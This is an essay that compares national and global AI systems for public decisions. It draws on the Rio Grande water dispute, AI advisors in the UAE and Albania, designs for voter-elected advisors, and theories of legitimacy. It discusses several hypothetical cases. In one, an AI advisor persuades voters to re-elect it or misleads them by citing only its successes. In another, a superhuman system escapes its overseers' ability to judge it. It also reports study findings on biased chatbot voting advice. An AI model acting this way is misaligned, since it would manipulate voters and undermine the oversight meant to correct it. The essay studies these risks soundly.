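# Competing National AI Systems or One Global System: Which Would Produce Better Collective Choices?

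## What is being compared

Governments have begun to ask AI systems for advice on public decisions, and some plan to let such systems make decisions themselves. If the practice spreads, each country could run its own system, perhaps one that its voters choose, or the whole world could rely on a single one. The question is which arrangement would lead to better collective choices. A collective choice is a decision made on a group's behalf that binds its members, such as a tax, a treaty or a quarantine. Very little literature addresses exactly this question. Most of the arguments come from political philosophy, the economics of federalism, game theory and experiments on current AI models, and they need some adapting before they apply.

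### A river in a drought

A 1944 treaty divides the water of the Rio Grande, which runs along the border between Texas and Mexico. The United States receives a third of the water that six Mexican tributaries carry into the river, and that third must average at least 350,000 acre-feet (about 432 million cubic metres) a year over each five-year cycle. In the last cycle, Mexico fell short by nearly 986 million cubic metres, according to US officials cited in Texas Public Radio's *Both sides are running out of water* (2026). That is about 46 per cent of what it owed.

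People on both sides of the river stand to lose. The last sugar mill in Texas closed in 2024 for lack of water, and a Texas A&M AgriLife study put the region's losses for 2023 at nearly a billion dollars. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, has to protect drinking water and the irrigation of three northern states. The two governments reached a deal in December 2025, days after President Trump threatened new tariffs (Fortune, 2025). Under the fuller terms that the US Department of Agriculture published in 2026, Mexico will deliver at least 350,000 acre-feet every year and follow a plan to clear its debt. By October 2026, Mexico had met the yearly minimum despite extreme drought, according to El Imparcial's *México cumple con la entrega mínima anual de agua del Río Bravo* (2026), though the US government considers the older debt unsettled.

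If each government had its own AI system to consult, Mexico's would forecast rain and reservoir levels, estimate the losses each cut would cause Mexican towns and farms, and recommend an offer and a point at which to walk away. The American system would do the same for Texas, and would probably also estimate how much tariff pressure Mexico could stand. The two systems might agree on every forecast and still recommend incompatible positions, because each would count only the losses on its own side of the river. The governments would then bargain much as they did in 2025, but with better information. A single global system would produce one forecast, count the losses on both sides together, and recommend the same division of the water to both governments, either of which could refuse it.

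Suppose the two countries dispute 100 million cubic metres of water worth $40 million to Mexican farmers and $60 million to Texan ones. A global system that minimises total financial losses would recommend sending the water to Texas. Two national systems can reach the same result if the Americans pay Mexico between $40 million and $60 million, since both sides then gain. But Mexico can get a higher price by overstating its loss. If it claims $70 million and the Americans believe it, no sale takes place and the two sides miss out on a combined gain of $20 million. The global system avoids this haggling only if it knows the true losses, and it may depend on the same two governments for that data.

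### Number, authority and replacement

These arrangements differ in how many systems there are, whether the systems advise or decide, and who can replace them. People who argue about "one AI or many" often treat these three differences as one.

The options differ in the number of AI systems and in how much authority those systems have. A national system serves one country and answers to it, a regional system does the same for a bloc of countries, and a global system serves every country. An AI advisor recommends public decisions while people or their representatives keep the power to decide. An AI ruler makes decisions that take effect without human approval.

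The line between advising and ruling is already blurred in the United Arab Emirates. In September 2026 its cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor", according to the state news agency WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). The system consists of 32 specialised advisors that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, link it to national priorities and present recommendations. This system only advises, but at the same meeting the cabinet approved a second one for issuing cabinet decisions with the support of agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out a series of actions by itself. The government had already announced, in WAM's *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), that half of its sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making".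 The Emirati specialists in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) insist that the Cabinet AI Advisor will not replace ministers' judgement or accountability. That may well be true at the start, but if ministers come to approve every recommendation without stopping to consider it, the advisor will in effect be ruling, and outsiders would have trouble noticing the change.

Albania's case is closer to the reverse, because its AI has a grand title but little authority. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual minister for public procurement, in September 2025, but said the government was not delegating final decisions to it. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that the opposition asked whom the police would arrest, and whether it would be the programmer, if Diella made a mistake or enabled a fraud. More than a year after the launch, the economy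 minister was promising that public procurement would begin using AI that autumn, according to a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026).

Voters did not pick the system in either country. The Emirati cabinet approved its advisor and can presumably withdraw it. Albanians can vote out Rama's government and hope that the next one retires Diella. A voter-chosen advisor would be a national system that the public selects and can replace by popular vote, though how such an election might work is a separate problem. A national system is not always easier to replace than a global one. A national AI ruler with no off-switch would be accountable to nobody, whereas a global advisor would be fairly easy to drop if its mandate lapsed every five years unless member states renewed it.

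The main combinations look like this:

| Arrangement | How many systems | Advises or decides | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter-chosen national advisors | One per country | Advises | Each country's voters |
| Government-chosen national advisors | One per country | Advises | Each government |
| National rulers | One per country | Decides | Voters or parliament, if the law leaves them a way to switch it off |
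| Regional advisors | One per bloc | Advises | The bloc's members, acting together |
| Global advisor, same settings everywhere | One | Advises | All countries together; a single country can only stop listening |
| Global advisor, settings by country | One, adjusted for each country | Advises | Each country changes its own settings; the core changes only by joint agreement |
| Global ruler | One | Decides | A world body, if one keeps enough power to do it |

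A regional AI system might suit a river shared by two countries, and the Rio Grande already has a human counterpart. The *Treaty Relative To The Utilization Of Waters Of Colorado And Tijuana Rivers* took over a joint boundary commission from 1889 and renamed it the International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC). The commission has not ended the dispute over water. In the IBWC's *Rio Grande White Paper*, stakeholders from both countries agree that lack of trust is the biggest obstacle to a solution, but they disagree about whether Mexico must deliver 350,000 acre-feet every year and about what "extraordinary drought" means. Sanchez, Mumme and Eckstein (2025) point out in *The extraordinary drought provision and the future of the Rio Grande* that both countries take proportional cuts in such a drought on the Colorado and the Upper Rio Grande, but not on the Lower Rio Grande. An AI advisor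 could calculate each country's share precisely once somebody had settled which reading of the treaty applies. It could also recommend a reading, but a government that distrusts the commission may distrust the advisor for the same reasons.

One global system with different settings for each country may combine the benefits of national and global systems when a choice affects only one country. Mexico could set the shared system to put drinking water ahead of export crops, and the United States could set it otherwise. This is harder with a river the two countries share, because the system cannot allocate the same water according to two conflicting sets of priorities. Somebody would still have to decide how much each country's settings count, which is what the countries disagreed about in the first place.

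### Singleton and multipolar

Discussions of a single world system often use the word "singleton". *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

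A global AI advisor is not a singleton, because governments can ignore it. A global AI ruler is one only if no army or rival system can resist it. A singleton can exist without a central machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a universal, self-enforcing moral code. He allows that a singleton may contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, so a hundred national AI systems could operate under one.

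"Multipolar" describes the other condition, in which several powers or AI systems hold enough strength that none controls the rest. This condition may not last, because a country or company might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Experts disagree about how likely that is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes one camp that expects the first builder of sufficiently advanced AI to gain such a lead, and another that expects AI to automate much work without letting any one actor prevail over the others. Someone in the first camp will see "many national systems" as a passing stage rather than a lasting alternative to one global system.

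### Four tests of a better choice

"Better" can mean several things here, and four of them cover most of what is at stake.

- The choice gets the facts right. The forecast of the river's flow, and of what a cut would do to crops and taps, turns out close to the truth.
- It fits what the people concerned want. No forecast settles how a lost harvest in Chihuahua compares with a lost citrus grove in Texas. The people concerned may also live on the far side of a border, where a national vote does not reach them.
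- People can correct it. Someone has to notice the mistake, have the power to reverse it, and do so before the damage becomes permanent.
- It avoids catastrophe. A bad harvest passes, while a war or a lasting loss of control over government may not. This needs a test of its own because an arrangement with good results in most years can still carry a small chance of ruin.

An arrangement can do well on one of these and badly on another, sometimes for the same reason. Suppose a global system misjudges one drought in ten, and each of two national systems, working with less data, misjudges one in five. The global system does better on the facts in both countries, but when it errs, in 10 per cent of droughts, both countries plan for water that is not there. If the national systems err independently, both are wrong together in only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of droughts. In another 32 per cent exactly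 one is wrong, and the disagreement between the forecasts gives people a reason to look again, which helps with correction. These advantages depend on the errors being independent. If both countries had adapted the same base model (a large general AI model that others adapt for their own use) and both versions inherited all its mistakes, they would be wrong together in 20 per cent of droughts, with no disagreement to warn them.

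Bostrom's case for and against a singleton splits in a similar way. He argues that a world with many independent powers may be unable to stop dangerous arms races, which counts against it on the test of catastrophe. But such a world can limit the damage when one state goes bad, because rivals can overtake that state, people can emigrate, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. None of these checks works under a bad singleton. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might reduce this hazard by maintaining different societies within itself, but people would then depend on the singleton staying good.

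### Hibbard's dilemma

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early statement of the problem for systems far more capable than people. He describes an AI system as scoring each possible outcome by a weighted sum,

U = Σ c(d) · u(d),

where u(d) is the value that person d places on the outcome, c(d) is the weight the system gives to that person, and the weights add up to 1. His example of unequal weights is an AI whose owners count in proportion to their shares. Carried over to countries, a purely national system is the case in which every resident has the same weight and every foreigner has none. The Mexican and American systems would then rank divisions of the river differently even with perfect forecasts. A global system could weight everyone equally. Hibbard prefers a version that also counts gains to the least satisfied people for more,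 and how much more is something that a single system would have to settle for the whole world.

Hibbard argues that several systems with different weights will compete. Their interactions are so difficult to predict that he finds it hard to be confident they will help people rather than harm them. A single system avoids that competition but holds absolute power over humanity, and with it the temptation to abuse that power. He calls the choice "a real dilemma" and does not resolve it. He allows that competing systems might calculate that cooperation protects the people they serve, share their models of the world and negotiate a common scoring rule. He also warns that rival nations and companies may fail to agree on a single system, and that those barely able to build their own may cut corners on its ethics.

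Comparing a good version of one option with a bad version of the other biases the answer. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) considers the objection that one well-aligned system, meaning one that reliably pursues what the people it serves intend or value, offers firmer safety guarantees than a poorly understood group of interacting systems. It replies that this is the wrong comparison, and that what matters is whether designers plan for interaction between systems from the start or leave it until deployment. The comparison does seem wrong, because a fair one would hold the quality of alignment fixed and set one good system beside many good ones, or one bad system beside many bad ones. But designers who plan carefully for interaction still have to decide how many systems there will be.

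There is at least a theoretical answer for the bad case, in which AI systems take what they can from people. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, analyzes this case using the economics of competing jurisdictions. If people can flee to a rival system, competition limits how much each system takes. A monopolist also has reason to hold back, because it depends on what people continue to produce, but people are worse off under it than under competing systems. The advantage of having many systems depends on people being able to leave, and some, such as citrus growers, cannot take their livelihood with them.

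## How a national AI advisor chosen by voters would work

People who cannot move away from a bad AI advisor might still be able to vote it out. Nobody seems to have published a full proposal for a national advisor that voters choose, but people have suggested parts of one, mostly in informal online discussions about an AI that would run the whole world. In *Manny's review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a comment thread on the book website Goodreads, Manny imagines several versions of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that would coordinate the world in different ways and stand for election at regular intervals. Another idea in the thread is that an AI could start in one small state as a test case, and other states would join once they saw that its citizens were better off. In another discussion, a forum user suggested giving an AI a term of office with a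 sunset clause, under which its authority would end on a fixed date unless people renewed it.

A second commenter in Manny's thread objected that a world with a legitimate way to hand over power would already have a world government, and so would probably not need the AI. The objection is weaker for a single country, which already has elections and a government, and weaker still if the AI only gives advice. Suppose Mexico wanted to elect an AI advisor and consult it on issues including the Rio Grande.

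### Who may enter, and with what mandate

Mexico's electoral authority would first have to decide who may enter a system. It could admit any company, university, party or public agency that discloses who built its system and who paid for it. If the rules are lax, one company could enter several near-identical versions. If the system with the most votes wins, three similar systems that together appeal to 60 per cent of voters might get 20 per cent each and lose to a rival with 40. Letting voters rank the entrants would mostly solve this. Strict rules also have a drawback, because few organisations can build a large model from scratch. Six entrants might be adaptations of two base models, which would give voters less choice than six separately built systems would.

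Each entrant also needs a mandate that states which decisions it advises on and what it should aim for. "Serve the Mexican people" is too vague because it leaves the developer to decide what serves them. "Put drinking water ahead of export crops" is clearer, but it does not settle whether to give up $40 million of crops to spare one town a week of rationing. Voters would learn more from a mandate that came with sample recommendations. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, describes a similar tool he built for his students in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. Users write a "constitution" for an AI voting advisor on one side of the screen and question the advisor on the other, so they can see how changing the wording changes the advice.

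The mandate should also tie the advisor to a particular version. Another of Hall's essays, Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, points out that companies can alter their models remotely, so Mexicans might elect one system in June and get advice from a different one by September. The electoral authority could keep a sealed copy and make every update pass the original tests. Even a system that nobody updates may change as it works. Hall's team found that AI agents adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists more often when given repetitive, grinding tasks.

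### Testing before the vote

Forecasting is the easiest skill to test. Past droughts make poor questions, because a system may have read about them during training, so the tests should concern events that have not happened yet. Hall recommends geopolitical forecasting as a hard test of political reasoning. But it takes a lot of forecasts to separate two good systems. Suppose one gets 85 per cent right and another 80 per cent. By the usual standard, the gap has to be at least two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

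0.05 ≥ 2 × √[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) / n]

This comparison requires about 460 forecasts from each system, or perhaps fewer if both answer the same questions. Testers could gather that many forecasts of next month's reservoir levels, but a system that predicts those well may not be good at predicting the effects of a trade deal in ten years.

Testers should also check that the advice stays the same when they reword the question. In one of Hall's experiments, an AI replicated professional advisors' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but he could easily flip its answers by slightly rewording a proposal. A ministry that drafts the questions for a national advisor could word them to get the answers it wants.

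No test can determine whether a system's values are right or wrong, but the electoral authority could put the same fifty dilemmas to every entrant and publish the answers. It would have to keep the dilemmas secret beforehand so that developers could not prepare for them.

### What the ballot asks

If the ballot lists the systems by name, voters can punish a bad developer, but many would probably follow their party's endorsement rather than the test results. The ballot could instead list sets of priorities, and the system with the best test results would follow the winning set. This seems to suit voters better, since most know more about what they want than about AI, but whoever writes the list has a good deal of power over the result. Either ballot should include the option of having no advisor.

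Voters might also get help from voting advice applications, websites that compare a user's answers with each party's positions. More than 21 million people used the German one, Wahl-O-Mat, in 2021. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) discusses research on the Swiss platform Smartvote in which small choices about the questions and the scoring substantially changed the recommendations. For example, suppose a voter scores 5 on each of two issues, system A scores 5 and 10, and system B scores 8 and 8. Adding up the gaps gives 5 for A and 6 for B, so A is the better match. Squaring the gaps first, so that large disagreements count for more, gives 25 for A and 18 for B, so B is the better match.

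### Terms, recall and rejected advice

A short term gives voters little evidence to judge an advisor by. An advisor that makes 30 major forecasts a year will have made 120 after four years. At that number, the gap between a system that is right 85 per cent of the time and one that is right 80 per cent of the time is only about one standard error, so voters could not reliably tell whether one system was better or just luckier. A longer term provides more evidence, but it also keeps a system in use after better ones have appeared. Losing entrants could keep publishing advice on the same decisions, so that challengers would have a record too. A sunset clause would prevent an advisor from staying on merely because nobody had acted to remove it. By the time the clause takes effect, though, ministries may no longer employ the people who used to do the analysis.

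A petition or a vote in parliament could trigger a recall. Even the 85 per cent system would get four or five major forecasts wrong in an average year, and its opponents could campaign for a recall over any of them. A government might also back a recall to remove an advisor that had criticised its budget. A high signature threshold and an independent report on the errors before the vote would help prevent both. The law should also specify whether the runner-up takes over after a recall or the country goes without an advisor until the next election.

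The government may reject the advisor's recommendations, but the law could require ministers to publish the advice and explain why they departed from it. Ministers may then approve nearly everything, because they could blame the advisor for bad advice but would have no excuse for rejecting good advice. The opposite could happen if an advisor that won 60 per cent of the vote disagreed with a government that won 45. Each could claim to speak for the voters, and it is hard to say what authority the advisor's vote would have. Some advice would also have to stay confidential for a time. If Mexico published its river advice during the negotiations, the Americans would learn the point at which it planned to walk away.

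### One advisor for the country, or one for each citizen

The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed a different system, in which each citizen has a software delegate that learns their views and votes on legislation for them. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) defends a very similar model, in which citizens decide how much freedom to give their agents and can step in on any vote. It quotes a 2024 paper by Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues, including Hidalgo, that distinguishes such delegates from a single AI politician "designed to 'listen to everyone'". A voter-chosen advisor is closer to the AI politician, but it leaves the decisions to people.

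The two designs can lead to different decisions even if every system does its job perfectly. Suppose advisors A and B disagree about water, taxes and quarantine rules, and each voter supports the advisor that they agree with on most issues:

| Share of voters | Water | Taxes | Quarantine | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | A | B | A |
| 20% | A | B | A | A |
| 20% | B | A | A | A |
| 40% | B | B | B | B |

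Advisor A wins with 60 per cent of the vote. But on each issue (water, taxes and quarantine), 60 per cent of voters agree with B, so personal delegates voting on one issue at a time would choose B's policy on all three. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox.

That counts in favour of delegates, but voting issue by issue can also produce contradictory choices, such as lower taxes together with higher spending. A national advisor could at least be given the whole budget to balance. Lavi worries that people could manipulate the delegates through the online material the delegates read, and that digital voting would put ballot secrecy at risk. Lavi's most pressing worry is that leaders would have to build the system and then hand over their own power to it.

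Hall's essay on political superintelligence uses the term for tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. It does not propose electing an AI. An AI delegate might follow school board meetings for a parent, claim benefits for them or suggest how to vote. New rules would stop the companies that own the models from controlling the delegates. Hall admits that this is hard to design. When he asked a group of AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost no substantive work done.

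In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that AI in a democracy should decentralise power rather than concentrate it. By that standard, an elected national advisor is a doubtful improvement, because a single system would shape the advice on every subject. Its one practical advantage over millions of personal delegates is that auditors would have only one system to inspect.

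### The nearest real cases

No country has let its voters choose an AI advisor. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that a National AI System would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, and the newer Cabinet AI Advisor goes further. The country's leaders chose both. Emiratis elect only half of an advisory national council, so they cannot vote out the cabinet or its AI.

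Albania's Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online portal. Edi Rama made it a minister, and parliament approved it with the rest of his cabinet, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Voters can remove it only by replacing the government. The national information agency, AKSHI, developed and runs the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors now allege that AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group, and have charged the agency's director. There is no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this, but the case makes an anti-corruption system run by AKSHI hard to trust.

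Almost a year after Diella's appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said her colleagues had only just finished drafting the project's technical specifications. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who answers for Diella's decisions. Rama still defends the project. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Diella was meant to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). He has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promises in Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand.

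Japanese voters have had more of a say. Team Mirai, a party founded by Takahiro Anno, builds AI tools to engage with voters. It won nearly four million votes and eleven seats in the 2026 lower house election, according to Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026). Voters can remove the party's human legislators at the next election, but they don't vote separately on its software.

Chatbot candidates come closest to putting an AI on the ballot, although a human has to stand in their place. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott ran as "AI Steve", promising to let a chatbot and its users guide his votes in parliament, and got 179 votes. That year, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make his decisions, and lost in the primary. If either man had won, voters could have removed him at a later election,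 but he would not have been obliged to follow the chatbot in the meantime.

### Could voters choose well?

Many voters would probably ask a chatbot which advisor to choose. One in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics, according to a survey by Hall and two colleagues. Komine and Hamada (2026) reported in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* that the practice was spreading in Japan. One Japanese voter suspected that ChatGPT was telling him what he wanted to hear, so he asked it to answer as a neutral third party (The Star, *Voters use AI to pick candidates in upcoming polls*, 2026). He still went to hear the party leaders speak before deciding.

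The best evidence on this kind of advice comes from the same election. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests from imaginary voters to five AI models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of the campaign. The voters differed in gender, region and whether they lived in a city, and most also stated a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues. Each model had to search the web and recommend one of eleven parties.

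Voters' opinions shifted the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while their demographic details shifted them by at most 7, which is roughly what one would want from a voting advisor. But all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though other parties held similar positions on the same issues. Four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did the same after the election. GPT-5 Mini refused to recommend any party in 20.2 per cent of cases, while the two versions of Grok never refused.

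Miyazaki and Hall blame the sources the models can reach. The Communist Party puts its newspaper online for free, and models often classify party pages as independent news, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect text for AI. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the models access to the newspapers and checking whether the advice changed. Their voters were also imaginary, and nobody measured whether real people would follow the advice.

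A German study used the opinions of real voters. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and asked Gemini 3 Flash to recommend a party to each. The answers covered taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, along with how much each issue mattered to the person. The researchers scored the match between a voter and party j as

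−Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|,

where wᵢ is the importance of issue i to the voter, xᵢ is the voter's position on it and zᵢⱼ is the party's. A score of zero means perfect agreement.

For a slim majority of voters, Gemini picked a party that matched their views better than the one they had voted for. It picked a worse match for just over 10 per cent. People with little interest in politics or little formal education gained the most. But the errors were systematic. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and it hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW. Random errors would largely cancel out across millions of voters, but consistent errors could decide a close election. Three issues are also a limited basis for choosing a party, as Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge.

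Choosing an AI advisor would be harder in some ways than choosing a party. Parties have records and familiar names, whereas a new system may have only its test results and its developer's advertising. Developers would have a strong incentive to fill the web with text that makes chatbots recommend their entrant. *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) already measures how much parties gain from rewriting text for this purpose. The company behind the voter's chatbot might even have its own entrant. Hall thinks a good voting advisor should accept the user's values but check candidates' claims against independent evidence. By that standard, the chatbot would have to read the official test results and disclose its maker's interest in the vote. With such help, voters could probably choose sensible priorities, but it is less clear that they could pick the best system.

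### Persuasion and re-election

An advisor that talks to voters can influence the elections meant to keep it in check, because voters would judge it partly by what it has told them. This could happen even if the AI had no goals of its own. A developer with a government contract to protect could train it to defend its record. Even if no developer did this, repeated elections would favour systems that are good at winning votes, and those may not give the best advice.

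AI systems are already good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI beat the debaters by a further 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as canvassers did.

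The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters they had coached. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which speakers were making things up. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes the design of an earlier study with over 76,000 participants and 19 models. That study similarly found that factual richness mattered more than personalisation or model size, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

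When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Even a small lasting effect could matter in an election, though. Suppose half of all voters consult the incumbent advisor during its term, and 2 in every 100 of them switch to it from the challenger as a result. That would raise its share of the vote from 49.5 to 50.5 per cent. If the conversations took place just before polling day and 13 in 100 switched, an advisor with 44 per cent support would also reach 50.5. These figures are illustrative, because the experiments measured agreement with policies, not votes. They also tested brief chats with strangers, whereas people might talk to a national advisor for years.

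Like a human politician, an AI advisor could persuade voters to re-elect it. Few people think politicians' persuasion makes elections worthless, but politicians speak in public, where opponents and journalists can answer them. An AI advisor could defend its record differently in each of millions of simultaneous private conversations.

One remedy for the incumbent's monopoly on persuasion is to let the losing systems keep publishing advice and talking to voters. This only works if the rivals are independent. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even when both sides have equal access to persuasive AI, power may shift to the companies that supply it, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If an incumbent and a challenger were built on the same company's model, that company would have influence over both campaigns.

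Independent auditors could examine a sample of the advisor's conversations and publish its errors. They would probably catch false claims, but the advisor could also mislead voters without saying anything false, by mentioning only its successful forecasts. Auditors would therefore need to compare its statements to voters with its full record of forecasts. They would also need users' consent or a reliable way to anonymize the conversations, because people's questions about politics can reveal how they vote.

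Limits on campaigning deal with the problem more directly. The law could bar the advisor from discussing its own re-election, stop its private conversations with voters in the last weeks before a vote, or limit its replies to human length and speed. The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that limiting length and speed would remove much of the advisor's advantage, though perhaps not its influence. But voters cannot easily judge an advisor that is not allowed to explain itself. A reasonable compromise would be to let it defend its record in one published statement, the same for every voter, with its rivals' replies printed alongside.

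## Who has the right to authorise such a system

A fair election among well-tested systems would settle which advisor Mexicans want. But the Texan farmers who share the river would have no vote in it, and it is unclear who could choose a system for the whole world. Philosophers call a decision-maker legitimate if it has the right to make decisions that bind people, whether or not it makes them well. The main argument for national systems is that only they can be legitimate at present. It has three premises and a conclusion:

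1. A decision that binds people needs the authorisation of the people it binds.
2. People have authorised a decision-maker only if they can contest its decisions and replace it.
3. Countries have working institutions for doing this, and the world as a whole does not.
4. Therefore a national system can be legitimate, and a global system cannot yet be.

This argument applies mainly to AI rulers. A global AI advisor that governments are free to ignore needs little more authorisation than an international weather service. The argument starts to apply to an advisor when ministers approve whatever it recommends. Mexican voters, for example, could then punish their ministers but could do nothing about the global system.

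### Good advice and the right to give orders

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. He calls the contrary assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to control his diet. Similarly, even if a global system divided rivers better than any two governments could, and waiting for a vote left people with less water, that alone would not give the system authority. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, but he argues that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and that nobody should have to obey an expert whose standing they can reasonably dispute.

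In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit on software. It let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about its limitations. The program could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that even if COMPAS predicted better than judges, which is doubtful, that would not give it the right to decide who goes to prison.

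The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directives do better at what they already have reason to do. An expert system could meet this test without an election. Farmers on both sides of the Rio Grande have reason to keep the river flowing, so a system that reliably helped them do it could have authority over both groups, regardless of the border. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for a governing AI, but it requires people to judge the system's record for themselves, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable. If it has managed the river for ten years, nobody knows what would have happened without it, and it may be able to influence the measures people use to judge it.

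### People a decision binds and people it affects

Even if binding decisions need authorisation, philosophers disagree about who must give it. According to the all-subjected principle, everyone who has to obey a decision should have a say in it. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests it affects should have a say. Suppose Mexico follows its advisor and keeps the disputed 100 million cubic metres of water. The decision binds Mexican officials and farmers, but it costs Texan farmers $60 million. The Texans have a claim to a say under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected principle.

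The all-affected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, seems fairer here, but it is hard to limit who qualifies. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which in turn depends on who the voters are and which options they have. If Mexicans vote on two irrigation plans that both leave the flow at the border unchanged, neither plan affects Texans. But if Texans could vote too, the ballot might have included a third plan. To avoid this circularity, Goodin counts everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and he accepts that this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Since that is impractical, a country might instead compensate the outsiders it harms.

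The all-subjected principle may also apply across borders. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state that uses the threat of force to keep foreigners out is coercing them, and so owes them a say in its border policy. David Miller, a political philosopher who defends national self-determination, replied that closing off one option does not coerce people who have decent alternatives. If Abizadeh is right, a national AI ruler that decided visa applications would also need authorisation from the applicants' countries. His argument is weaker for the river, because Mexico uses no force against Texans when it keeps its water.

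A national vote leaves out some of the people a decision affects, while a global vote would let eight billion people decide about a river that most of them will never see. A body elected by the people who live along the Rio Grande would fit the problem better than either. Some philosophers would go further and give people votes in proportion to what they have at stake. But if $60 million were at stake in Texas and $40 million in Mexico, Texans would have 60 per cent of the votes and could take the water every time. Both sides would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses, just as they do when they bargain.

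### The power to contest and replace

The philosopher Philip Pettit's view of freedom supports Premise 2. He holds that people are unfree if somebody can interfere with them at will, even if they never use that power. By this standard, a kind AI ruler still dominates people unless they can control it. Rost applies the test to a superintelligence with a limited constitutional mandate, which human institutions can override and must periodically renew. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and still finds that people would lose the ability to check it.

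Rost compares overseeing such a system with overseeing a central bank. Outsiders may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint another. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. Rost argues that they would all fail together for a system far more capable than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers being able to judge how well the system is doing. Better tools for inspecting AI could solve part of the problem, but they would not help if humans could not understand the system's reasoning even with full access to it.

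One might object that Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, so a superhuman ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which they would not do if he had rigged them. This only partly answers the objection, since people run all of those institutions. But his argument creates a problem for the case for national systems. If Mexicans could not judge an AI ruler's decisions, an election to replace it would give them little control, and the ruler's being Mexican would not make it more legitimate. National elections have an advantage only while voters can assess what they are voting on, as they can with an advisor that publishes its forecasts.

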